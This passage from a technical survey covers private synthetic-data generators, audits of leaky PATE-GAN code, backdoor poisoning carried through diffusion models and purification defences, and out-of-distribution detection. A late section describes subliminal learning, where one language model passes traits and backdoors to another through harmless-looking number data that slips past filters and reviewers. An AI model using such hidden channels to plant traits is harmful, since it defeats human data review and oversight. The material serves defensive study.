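In their experiments, the discriminator had 1.72 million weights, and each step used about 128 real and 128 generated images. With every gradient clipped to length 1, the sum can't be longer than about 256. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, so its length is about 1,300. Each step is therefore mostly noise, and the discriminator can improve only because the noise points in a different direction each time and partly cancels out over many steps.

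The remedy is to give the discriminator more steps before each generator step. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the total number of noisy discriminator steps stays at 450,000 and only the number of generator steps falls. Bie and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image network extracts from real and generated images; lower is better. At an epsilon of 10, increasing the number of discriminator steps per generator step from one to 50 cut the FID on handwritten digits from 205.3 to 18.5 and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images from 40.3% to 93.0%.

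Adding less noise was a poor substitute for extra discriminator steps. Less noise per step uses up the privacy budget in fewer steps, and the best accuracy reached this way was 57.5%. In an ordinary GAN, which has no noise to compensate for, taking ten discriminator steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 91.3%. These results make a good case that the imbalance was the real problem. With ten discriminator steps per generator step, the private GAN did best at an epsilon of about 2.85. Its output then collapsed towards near-identical 6s and 7s, so using the rest of the budget made the data worse.

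Larger batches help for the same reason, since they lengthen the sum of the gradients relative to the noise. Adding these, and raising the number of discriminator steps whenever the discriminator fell behind, brought the private GAN to 95.1%. Bie and colleagues set this beside published results for other methods on the same digits:

| Generator | Accuracy at epsilon 1 | Accuracy at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|
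| PATE-GAN | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| G-PATE | 58.8% | 80.9% |
| Retuned DPGAN | 81.3% | 95.1% |
| Private diffusion model (DPDM) | 95.3% | 97.3% |

The figures come from different papers with different classifiers, but the gaps are too wide for these differences to explain. The plain method, properly tuned, beat the more elaborate GANs that researchers had designed to replace it, and a diffusion model later beat the tuned GAN.

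### Diffusion models and borrowed knowledge

DPDM trains a diffusion model with the same clipping and noise. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model does not have to be kept in balance with a discriminator, which is probably part of its advantage. In every training step, DPDM also trains the model to remove several different amounts of noise from each image, which makes the gradient steadier without any additional privacy loss.

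Newer methods learn what images look like from public data, where no privacy noise is needed, and use the privacy budget only to learn what makes the private images different. In an early example, *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks with Model Inversion* (2022), Chen, Cheung and colleagues trained a GAN on public images and searched for the input that made it reproduce each private image as closely as possible. They then trained a much smaller private GAN to generate such inputs. On five classes of photographs at an epsilon of 10, classifier accuracy was 67%, compared with 28% for an ordinary private GAN.

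PrivImage trains a diffusion model with a privacy guarantee. It takes a noisy count of the kinds of object in the private images and trains the model on public images of similar kinds. It then fine-tunes the model on the private images, clipping the gradients and adding noise to them. DP-LoRA starts from a pretrained diffusion model and trains only a small set of added weights, so fewer gradient values need noise.

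Private Evolution uses a pretrained model to generate a batch of images, without training it on the private ones. The data holder matches each private image to the most similar generated image, counts the matches for each generated image, and adds noise to the counts. The data holder then keeps the images with the highest noisy counts and uses the model to produce variations of them. After several rounds, the generated images become more similar to the private ones. The method needs only a model that can produce variations of an example, so in principle it could work for text with a language model that rewrites passages.

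Gong and colleagues compared DPGAN, DPDM, PrivImage, DP-LoRA and Private Evolution on the same datasets. The table shows how accurately classifiers trained on synthetic images label real test images, first at an epsilon of 1 and then at 10. Random guessing would score about 10% on the photographs and satellite images and about 50% on the tissue slides.

| Generator | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | Tissue slides (Camelyon) |
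|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 26.2%, 30.5% | 39.4%, 38.2% | 83.2%, 79.6% |
| DPDM | 28.9%, 36.8% | 48.8%, 72.8% | 80.6%, 79.5% |
| PrivImage | 74.5%, 78.4% | 47.3%, 71.0% | 82.8%, 82.9% |
| DP-LoRA | 64.6%, 77.2% | 70.7%, 83.6% | 84.1%, 87.0% |
| Private Evolution | 64.6%, 75.3% | 32.1%, 36.8% | 63.3%, 64.9% |
| Real images, no privacy | 93.1% | 97.5% | 87.7% |

On photographs, public pretraining improves the synthetic data from useless to fairly good. But the private photographs resemble the public ones, unlike a hospital's images. On the tissue slides, PrivImage did no better than the plain GAN at an epsilon of 1, and Private Evolution, which can only select from what its pretrained model can generate, was not far above guessing. DP-LoRA held up best of the three methods, and on the tissue slides it came within a point of the real images at an epsilon of 10.

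Better-looking images did not always train more accurate classifiers. On photographs at an epsilon of 10, Private Evolution had the best FID (9.2, against 13.1 for PrivImage and 138.7 for the plain GAN), but classifiers trained on PrivImage's output were more accurate.

Public pretraining also narrows the privacy guarantee, which covers people in the private dataset but not those in the public one. Gong and colleagues excluded LAION, a huge collection of web images, because of privacy and copyright concerns. If the pretraining data contained some of the hospital's images, the noise added later would not protect those patients.

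Gong and colleagues found that, with a very small privacy budget of around 0.2, adding noise to a compact summary of the data works better than adding it to gradients. A summary has few numbers to protect, and this approach works well for tables.

### Tables

Marginals are a natural way to summarise a table. They are counts over a few columns at a time, such as the number of patients with each combination of age band and diagnosis. A marginal-based generator adds noise to some of these counts and builds a synthetic table that agrees with the noisy counts. Each patient adds 1 to only one cell of each marginal, so the noise can be modest. PrivBayes uses the noisy counts to fit a network of dependencies between columns, much like the BayNet generator that Stadler and colleagues attacked.

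*Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains another method, MWEM, which starts from a crude guess at the data. It privately selects an informative question about the data, gets a noisy answer, reweights the guess to agree with that answer, and repeats. Rosenblatt and colleagues also built private versions of CTGAN, and proposed splitting the privacy budget when the holder knows what the data is for. One part is used to train a generator that produces every column except the one to be predicted, and the rest is used to train a private classifier that fills in that column.

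Researchers disagree about whether GANs or marginal-based methods are better for tables. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) summarises the benchmarks. Several found PATE-GAN among the best for training classifiers, ahead of marginal-based methods such as PrivBayes and MST, especially on tables with many columns, though it was not the best at matching the data's overall statistics. Another benchmark, which used only tables with fewer than 25 columns, found that PATE-GAN could not beat simple baselines. A plausible explanation is that marginals suit narrow tables and GANs suit wide ones, where counting every combination is impractical. However, the favourable results came from PATE-GAN software that doesn't provide the privacy it promises.

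### Does the software keep the promise?

The limit on membership inference also works in reverse. If an attack detects members at a given rate, epsilon can't be smaller than

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

If an attack detects 60% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, for example, epsilon must be at least 4.1, even if the documentation lists a lower value. Auditors use cautious estimates of both rates to avoid wrongly reporting a broken guarantee because of chance.

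Ganev and colleagues audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by members of the team that invented it. They trained 2,000 generators for each implementation and each of two attacks, half with the target record and half without, all with a claimed epsilon of 1. The attacker saw only the synthetic data. All six implementations leaked more than that epsilon allows, both on a tiny dataset built to expose problems and on real medical records of cervical cancer.

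The code contained 19 privacy violations. Two implementations had no teachers, only one ordinary discriminator trained on every record. In a third, an indexing mistake gave all the teachers the same slice of the data. One programmer had used ^ to raise a number to a power, but in Python that symbol is a different operator. Four implementations took each column's range directly from the private records, a shortcut that had exposed outliers in Stadler and colleagues' experiments.

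The two implementations closest to the published design also leaked. Ganev and colleagues suggest the cause may be a difference between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of the voting method it builds on, in which case even a bug-free implementation would not be enough to prevent leaks. They reported the bugs in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although two of the libraries were each getting more than 4,500 downloads a month.

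Researchers have also raised concerns about methods other than PATE-GAN. Ganev and colleagues cite earlier audits that found bugs in software for PrivBayes and MST, so marginal-based methods need checking too. Gong and colleagues left DP-Promise, a leading diffusion method, out of their benchmark because they believe it doesn't strictly satisfy differential privacy.

They also found a privacy leak in how several studies report results. These studies trained a classifier on synthetic images and kept whichever version scored best on the real test images, which inflates the score and uses private data without counting it toward the privacy budget. Choosing the version by a noisy score on separate real images lowered accuracy by an average of 1.33 points at an epsilon of 1, while choosing it by its score on synthetic images lowered accuracy by 4.48 points.

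### Small groups pay the most

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a generator's output, so it can suppress facts that depend on a single record. The Dutch record in Yao and colleagues' census data is one example, because CTGAN produced Dutch rows only when it had trained on that record. If a differentially private generator has zero probability of producing Dutch rows without the record, its probability of producing them with the record can be at most delta. Since delta is set very small, the generator must almost always leave Dutch people out, even when the training data includes one.

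For a group of k people the limit loosens to e^(kε), so the generator retains the patterns of larger groups better than those of smaller ones. Training makes this worse because clipping reduces the large weight changes that examples of a rare class often require, and there are too few of these examples for their effect to stand out from the noise.

The fraud data in Ganev and colleagues' tests is extremely imbalanced, with only 0.17% of its records fraudulent. At an epsilon of 1, classifiers trained on the output of three of the six implementations had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, whereas the original PATE-GAN paper had reported 0.874. The two implementations that gave each teacher its own share of the data did better, at 0.63 and 0.74, which fits earlier claims that voting harms small groups less than noisy gradients do.

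The first official implementation reached 0.876 once Ganev and colleagues supplied the exact number of frauds in the training data, as its code expected. So the published result seems to have depended on private information that the guarantee didn't cover. Adding the standard noise for a count would have protected this number. With an epsilon of only 0.1, the noisy count would be off by about ten on average, which a bank with several hundred fraud cases could easily tolerate.

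## Does generated training data remove poison or pass it on?

A hospital that trains its generator with differential privacy limits what the synthetic records can reveal about any one patient, but those records may still be unsafe to train on. If someone tampered with the original records before the generator was trained, a classifier trained on the synthetic ones could learn a backdoor.

### Why a generator copies poison

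Training pushes a generator to match its training data, including any poisoned records. If 1% of a hospital's records combine a trigger with a false diagnosis, a generator that fits the data perfectly will produce that combination in about 1% of its rows. A classifier trained on the generated rows should learn the backdoor about as well as it would have from the original records.

A generator could still leave out rare poison, just as it can leave a rare medical condition out of a synthetic table. But if the poison is in 1% of the records, a perfect generator has only about a 0.004% chance of omitting it from a table of 1,000 rows, so the poison would probably be lost only if the generator failed to learn it. This could happen through mode collapse or, if the trigger is a faint pattern of pixels, because the generator tends to blur fine detail. IndHist, which samples every column separately,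 would break any link between a trigger and a label, but also the link between symptoms and diagnosis that the classifier is supposed to learn.

### Experiments on poisoned generators

Pan, Yao and colleagues (*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, 2023) tested whether diffusion models pass on the kind of poison used in BadNets. In one experiment they took photographs from ten classes, added a trigger to some that did not show garbage trucks, and captioned those "A photo of a garbage truck". The poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and no real picture of a garbage truck had the trigger. They trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on this set and generated 1,000 images from the garbage-truck caption.

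Of these, 54% had the trigger and showed something else, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the trigger, and only 26.1% were normal garbage trucks. In total, 73.4% had the trigger, which Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. About half of the training images captioned as garbage trucks already had the trigger, if the ten classes were equal in size, so the share with the trigger grew by much less than a jump from 10% to 73.4% would suggest. The model also put the trigger on garbage trucks, which never had it in training. A routine quality check on other captions would have missed this, since the poisoned model's FID was 22.88 and a clean model's was 22.91.

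With 1% poison, most of the extra triggers appeared on images that matched their caption. Pan and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the output of these lightly poisoned models resist the backdoor. A plausible reason is that a classifier can recognise the truck itself, so it relies less on the trigger. But the attacker chooses the amount of poison, so a defender can't count on it being low.

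Poison can also spoil a generator's output. Rudavskyy and Miri (2022), in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, trained four types of GAN on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), replacing 10% or 20% of the images with decoys. Some decoys were crude images from a barely trained GAN, altered so that a discriminator would rate them as real. Others were real images, altered so that a discriminator would rate them as fake. They repeated each of the 32 combinations 50 times. An attack counted as successful only if it clearly worsened the FID compared with both a clean GAN and a GAN trained on the same amount of unaltered junk.

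| Type of GAN | Successful attacks on digits (out of 4) | Successful attacks on clothing (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional GAN with an added classifier | 3 | 1 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein GAN with slope penalty | 4 | 4 |

The 19 failures don't show that those GANs removed the decoys, because a GAN could be worse than one trained on clean data and still no worse than one trained on junk. The researchers also estimated the effect of filtering the data with Defense-GAN, which uses a GAN trained on clean data to spot altered images. Three attacks still worked after a filter had discarded 20–30% of the dataset, all on the slope-penalty GAN trained on clothing. The damage was modest. The median FID was 130 in the worst of these cases, compared with 119 for junk alone. The study measured image quality, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor would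 have reached a classifier.

### Cleaning a training set with a generative model

A defender can also keep the real training images and pass each one through a generative model to remove an attacker's alteration, a method called purification. Purification of training sets has worked best against clean-label poison that changes each pixel only slightly.

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, built two purifiers. One is an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number called its energy, which is low for images that resemble its training data. The procedure is as follows:

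1. Train the energy-based model on images from another source, which the attacker hasn't touched.
2. Take an image from the suspect training set and move it a little towards lower energy, adding some random noise.
3. Repeat this 150 times for every image.
4. Train the classifier on the purified images in the usual way, with their original labels.

Each step follows the formula

new x = x − s∇G(x) + √(2s) × noise

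where G(x) is the energy of image x, ∇G(x) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and s is the step size. The noise gradually wipes out the attacker's fine pattern, while the pull towards lower energy keeps the image looking natural. With too many steps, a horse could turn into some other animal. At about 150 steps, a purified poisoned image becomes closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version.

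The other purifier is a diffusion model that adds 75 steps of noise to each image and then removes it. Bhat and colleagues trained it on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels. This made it poor at generating images from scratch but better at cleaning them.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, replaced the hundreds of small steps with a single pass through a network. The network compresses each image into an 8×8 grid, replaces each cell with the nearest of 512 learned codes, and rebuilds the image. The codes are too coarse to carry the poison. During training, a discriminator pushes the rebuilt images to look real, but it isn't what removes the poison. Without the discriminator, the defence stayed strong, though the images were blurry and the classifier was less accurate.

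The table shows results against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack that poisoned 1% of the training images. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are collections of small photographs in ten classes. Each cell gives the attack's average success rate, then the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0%, 94.9% | 62.1%, 86.3% |
| JPEG compression | 1.8%, 92.9% | 18.9%, 81.1% |
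| PureGen, energy-based | 1.4%, 92.9% | 7.7%, 82.4% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.6%, 91.0% | 4.8%, 79.4% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 1.6%, 94.6% | not tested |

Saving the images as JPEGs worked almost as well as PureGen on CIFAR-10, which suggests that this poison is fragile. The purifiers were worth using on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has many more classes, the diffusion purifier stopped a different attack completely but cut accuracy from 65.2% to 50.5%. The energy-based purifier let 2% of attacks through and kept accuracy at 63.3%.

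A purifier can still defend against poison when its own training data is poisoned. When Bhat and colleagues poisoned the purifier's training data with Narcissus, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, with one exception. An attack with twice the usual limit on pixel changes succeeded 17.7% of the time against an energy-based purifier trained on equally strong poison. Branch and colleagues trained their purifier on the poisoned set itself. A purifier probably has less opportunity to reproduce the poison than a generator that starts from noise, because it starts from an existing image and only has to clean it up.

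PureGen was less effective against stronger poison. When the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, equal to one whole class, the Narcissus attack succeeded 52.5% of the time against the energy-based purifier and 6.4% against the diffusion one. When the attacker could also change pixels by twice as much, Narcissus succeeded at least 53.8% of the time against every version of PureGen, including combinations of the two purifiers.

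The bigger gap in the evidence is that these benchmarks don't test adaptive attacks. Their poisons come from earlier work, and the designers didn't optimise them to survive purification. An attacker who knew about the purifier could run candidate poisons through a similar model and keep those that survived, or choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a pair of glasses. A purifier trained on ordinary photographs would probably leave the glasses in place.

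*ECLIPSE* (2024) describes a diffusion purifier trained on very few clean images, and reports that the purifier withstood an adaptive attack devised by its own designers. This is some evidence that it works, but designers have little incentive to break their own defence. *ADBM* (2024), which studies purifying inputs while a model is in use, found that earlier adaptive tests of a leading diffusion method had been too weak.

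Purification also removes protections that people add to their own images. Artists use tools such as Glaze to add faint changes that make their work less useful for training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, ran a small number of unprotected images through such tools and trained a diffusion model on the before-and-after pairs to undo the changes. On CIFAR-10, one protection had cut a classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 13.5%, and their method generally restored accuracy almost fully. An attacker can therefore learn a lot by querying a public protection tool, and could study a public purifier in the same way.

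### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy offers a limit that holds against adaptive attacks too. Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned records to the data, one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so after k additions, leaving out the small allowance δ,

P[outcome with the poison] ≤ e^(kε) × P[outcome without it]

By post-processing, this also covers a classifier trained on the synthetic data. The outcome could be the classifier misdiagnosing a particular patient.

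| Poisoned records | Factor at epsilon 0.1 | Factor at epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 100 | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

If the wrong diagnosis had a 0.1% chance without the poison, ten poisoned records could raise that chance to at most 0.27% at an epsilon of 0.1. At an epsilon of 1, the bound exceeds 100% with seven records, so it provides no guarantee. If the attacker alters existing records instead of adding new ones, each alteration counts as one removal and one addition, so k doubles. The allowance δ also grows, becoming about 12,800 times as large for ten records at an epsilon of 1.

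Poisoning attacks typically use far more than ten records. One per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 500, and limiting the factor to 2.7 for that many would require an epsilon of 0.002. The private image generators in Gong and colleagues' benchmark already lost a lot of accuracy at an epsilon of 1. So the guarantee helps against someone who can add a handful of records, but hardly at all against someone who supplies 1% of a large dataset.

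Even when the bound is too weak to guarantee any protection, the attack may fail, because clipping and noise may still weaken the poison. But anyone relying on that needs to test it. Bhat and colleagues note that gradient matching, one of the attacks in their benchmark, has worked despite differential privacy. The guarantee also limits only how much the poison can change the outcome, so a classifier that would have been wrong about the patient anyway can still be wrong. It doesn't cover poison in the public data used to pretrain a generator.

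### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Reading synthetic data before using it may not be enough to catch poison. In 2025 research on subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection to the trait.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a researcher gives a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. After training on the teacher's answers, a student model favours cats more than before when asked about animals. In the original work, a filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but the trait still got through. Code and written-out reasoning also carried traits. Later experiments have transferred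 backdoors this way, as well as harmless preferences, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights. If the teacher and student began as the same network, training the student on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, tends to move the student's weights in the same direction that the teacher's moved. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared start.

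That now looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. Control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students ended up more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in probability among those students. All rows but the last use versions of Pythia, a family of small language models.

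| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make transfer through numbers far stronger. The models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

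Preferences pass between different models more easily through other kinds of training data. When the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of identical models showed no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

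The signal in the numbers seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier work on larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. In either case, the signal is spread over thousands of individually harmless rows, so a reviewer reading them one by one would find nothing to object to.

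Checking the teacher's behaviour helps but isn't enough. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. A test on one student is also weak evidence about another, because models differ in how readily they absorb a trait. Some newer methods look for suspicious subsets of a dataset or for traces in the student's weights. Another mitigation combines models trained on several datasets, so that a trait present in only a minority of the datasets doesn't show in the output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this doesn't stop any one model from learning the trait.

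Anyone buying or downloading synthetic text is safer finding out which model wrote it and how that model was trained, preferring a teacher unrelated to the student, and testing the student after training. Differential privacy does not replace these checks, because it limits the influence of the private records but does not cover traits the language model acquired from its pretraining or instructions.

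## What does a discriminator's score say about an unfamiliar input?

Training a GAN produces a discriminator as well as a generator. The discriminator's score measures whether an input is more typical of the real data than of the generator's output. An unfamiliar input may resemble neither, so flagging new inputs that the discriminator scores as fake does not test how unusual they are.

### What the best discriminator computes

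Hold the generator fixed. Write p_data(x) for the density of real data at an input x, and p_g(x) for the density of generated data there. The discriminator's side of the GAN game then amounts to maximising this quantity, separately for every x:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

Raising D(x) increases the first term and decreases the second. The two effects balance where p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the best possible discriminator, as Goodfellow and colleagues proved:

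D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls this "a local density-ratio object", because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities at x. Where real data is three times as dense as generated data, the score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if both densities were a million times smaller, so the score doesn't measure rarity.

If the generator is perfect, the optimal discriminator gives a score of 1/2 to every input that can occur, common or rare, so it can't be used to screen for unusual ones. Where neither the real nor the generated data has any density, the formula for the score gives 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined there. A trained network still outputs a number for such an input, but its training doesn't determine what that number should be.

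For example, suppose the real data follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The generator is slightly off and produces the same curve centred on 0.5. Dividing one density by the other and simplifying gives

D*(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5x − 0.125))

| Input x | Real density | Generated density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.994 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.755 |
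| 0 | 0.399 | 0.352 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.130 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.008 |

The real data would produce a value as low as −10 only about once in 10²³ draws, yet the discriminator scores −10 as more real than practically every real example. It gives 10, which is equally unlikely, a score near zero. The score falls from left to right because the generator's output sits a little too far to the right. A threshold that flags the lowest-scoring 5% of real data would therefore flag everything above about 1.64 and nothing below it. If half of the unfamiliar inputs were at −10 and half at 10, the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

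Switching to a Wasserstein GAN would not help, because the best critic's score for these two curves is −x plus a constant, which ranks all inputs in the same order as the discriminator's score.

Real discriminators don't follow the formula exactly. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that ordinary alternating training can't keep the discriminator at its optimum if both networks learn at the same rate and the number of discriminator steps is fixed. A partly trained discriminator may therefore screen better or worse than an optimal one would. In the example, no training set would contain anything near −10, so a real network's score there would depend on how it happened to extrapolate.

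### Generating outliers at the edge of the data

The bell-curve example is easy to fix by also training the discriminator to give low scores to outliers, meaning examples from outside the real distribution. By the same derivation, the bottom of the fraction then includes their density. With as many outliers as real examples, spread evenly between −20 and 20, the score at −10 falls from 0.994 to practically zero, while the score at 0 falls only from 0.531 to 0.514. With these outliers and no generator, the score would rank inputs by the density of the real data, as a likelihood does, which causes other problems.

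Training outliers can easily cover the space of possible inputs when each input is a single number. But a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and outliers spread evenly over all possible images would almost all be noise. Designers therefore have to choose which outliers are worth training on.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed training classifiers on outliers close to the real data. They trained a small classifier to separate two clusters of points in a plane and to give outliers low confidence. When they scattered 100 outliers over a large square, the classifier remained confident in empty areas near the clusters. Drawing the 100 outliers from a smaller square around the clusters limited its confidence to the clusters themselves, even when it was tested over the whole large square.

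To produce such outliers for images, they changed the generator's goal:

min over G, max over D of β E[KL(uniform ‖ P(y | G(z)))] + E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here P(y | G(z)) is the set of class probabilities that a classifier gives to a generated image. The KL term measures how far those probabilities are from equal, and β is its weight. This term pushes the generator away from images that the classifier classifies confidently, which are usually in the densest parts of the data. The other two terms are the ordinary GAN objective and pull the generator back towards the data. Together, the terms are intended to make the generator produce images at the edge of the real distribution.

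The classifier trains alongside the GAN. It learns to label real images correctly and to assign equal probability to every class for generated ones. After training, the classifier's highest class probability is the familiarity score, so the discriminator is not used in screening.

The table shows the share of outliers that this score caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data. A random detector would catch 5%.

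| Classifier's training | House numbers (SVHN) | Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | Scenes (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.7% | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| With real house numbers as outliers | 99.8% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| With generated outliers | 25.4% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

Training on house numbers made the classifier almost perfect at detecting house numbers and slightly worse at detecting anything else. The generated outliers gave a smaller but broader improvement. When house numbers were the familiar data, the method detected 98.9% of scenes, compared with 46.3% after ordinary training.

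These results were good evidence for generated outliers at the time, but the test was not blind, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose settings such as β and the learning rate. Even with that help, the detector missed most of the outliers when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data.

Later work also found that the generator leaves parts of the real data's boundary uncovered. In low-dimensional toy experiments, *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found that the generated points were close to the real data, but the gaps in coverage made the resulting detector worse. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports the same problem even after much tuning. Lee and colleagues had tried an extra term that pushes generated samples apart. This term raised detection of scenes from 39.1% to 49.1%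 but lowered detection of house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%.

Researchers also disagreed about what the classifier should do with the outliers. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers* favours giving them a class of their own. Lee and colleagues had tested this and found it worse than training the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities across the existing classes. With ODIN, a refined confidence score, for example, the extra class gave an AUROC of 0.483 on scenes, compared with 0.731 for equal probabilities. But their test used real house numbers as the training outliers, so it is weak evidence about outliers placed at the edge of the data.

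### Checking whether the generator can rebuild an input

Another approach uses the generator to judge the input. In 2017, Thomas Schlegl and colleagues introduced AnoGAN to find signs of disease in medical scans. They trained a GAN only on healthy scans. For each new scan x, AnoGAN searches for the noise z that makes the generator reproduce it as closely as possible, then computes

suspicion = (1 − λ) × |x − G(z)| + λ × |f(x) − f(G(z))|

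The first part is the reconstruction error, which compares the scan with its copy pixel by pixel. The second compares their features, the numbers that a middle layer of the discriminator computes from each image. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. A generator trained only on healthy tissue should be unable to reproduce a lesion, so a diseased scan should differ noticeably from its copy. The score doesn't include the discriminator's real-or-fake output, which avoids the problem in the bell-curve example.

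AnoGAN is slow because it has to search for z separately for each input. Its successors train an encoder, a network that estimates z in one pass. One design, the BiGAN, trains the encoder together with the GAN and gives the discriminator each image paired with its z. *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016) derives the best discriminator for such pairs. That discriminator's score is again one density divided by the sum of two, so it has the same weakness.

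Reconstruction error has a different weakness in that it depends partly on how complex an image is. A crowded street is hard to reconstruct even if the generator trained on similar streets, while a simple unfamiliar image might be easy.

In *Cascade Watchdog* (2021), Amigo, Bui and colleagues combined reconstruction error with generated outliers. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on handwritten digits. It flagged 9,347 of 10,000 pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. They then used a GAN to turn each digit into an altered version that the autoencoder could only just rebuild acceptably. Because each generated image had to stay close to the digit it came from, the generator could not keep producing the same few images.

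A second classifier learned to separate real digits from altered ones, then checked the 653 clothing pictures that the autoencoder had missed. On average over ten runs, it caught 39.8% of them with no additional false alarms, or 77% with false alarms on 3% of the digits. Together, the two stages caught about 96% of all the clothing in the first case and 98.5% in the second. The pictures that still got through had angles, ovals and strokes like those of digits. This is an easy test because clothing and digits are very different. The 77% also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

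### OpenGAN

Reconstruction error was popular partly because earlier researchers had found the discriminator's own score to be a poor detector. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, argued that the score works well if the right discriminator is chosen. Their objective adds real outliers to the GAN game:

max over D, min over G of E[log D(x)] + λ₁ E[log(1 − D(outlier))] + λ₂ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The best discriminator is then

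D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + λ₁ p_outlier(x) + λ₂ p_g(x))

This version still gives low scores wherever the real outliers are dense, even if the generator becomes perfect. The generator is meant to supply difficult examples in places that the real outliers don't cover.

Kong and Ramanan also saved the discriminator repeatedly during training and kept the version that best separated familiar images from a validation set of real outliers. The final version and the one with the lowest training error both failed, which fits the formula, since a discriminator trained against a good generator eventually can't tell real images from generated ones. They trained the GAN on features from an existing classifier instead of on pixels, so the generator had to produce only a short list of numbers that looked like a summary of an image.

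A simpler version, OpenGAN-0, uses outliers to choose the discriminator but not to train it. To test it, Kong and Ramanan trained on six of a dataset's ten classes and treated the other four as unfamiliar. The table compares its AUROC with that of other scores.

| Score | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (CIFAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.977 | 0.886 | 0.757 |
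| Nearest neighbour, features | 0.981 | 0.888 | 0.801 |
| BiGAN reconstruction error, pixels | 0.976 | 0.822 | 0.924 |
| BiGAN discriminator, pixels | 0.986 | 0.880 | 0.968 |
| BiGAN reconstruction error, features | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.967 |
| BiGAN discriminator, features | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.971 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.973 |

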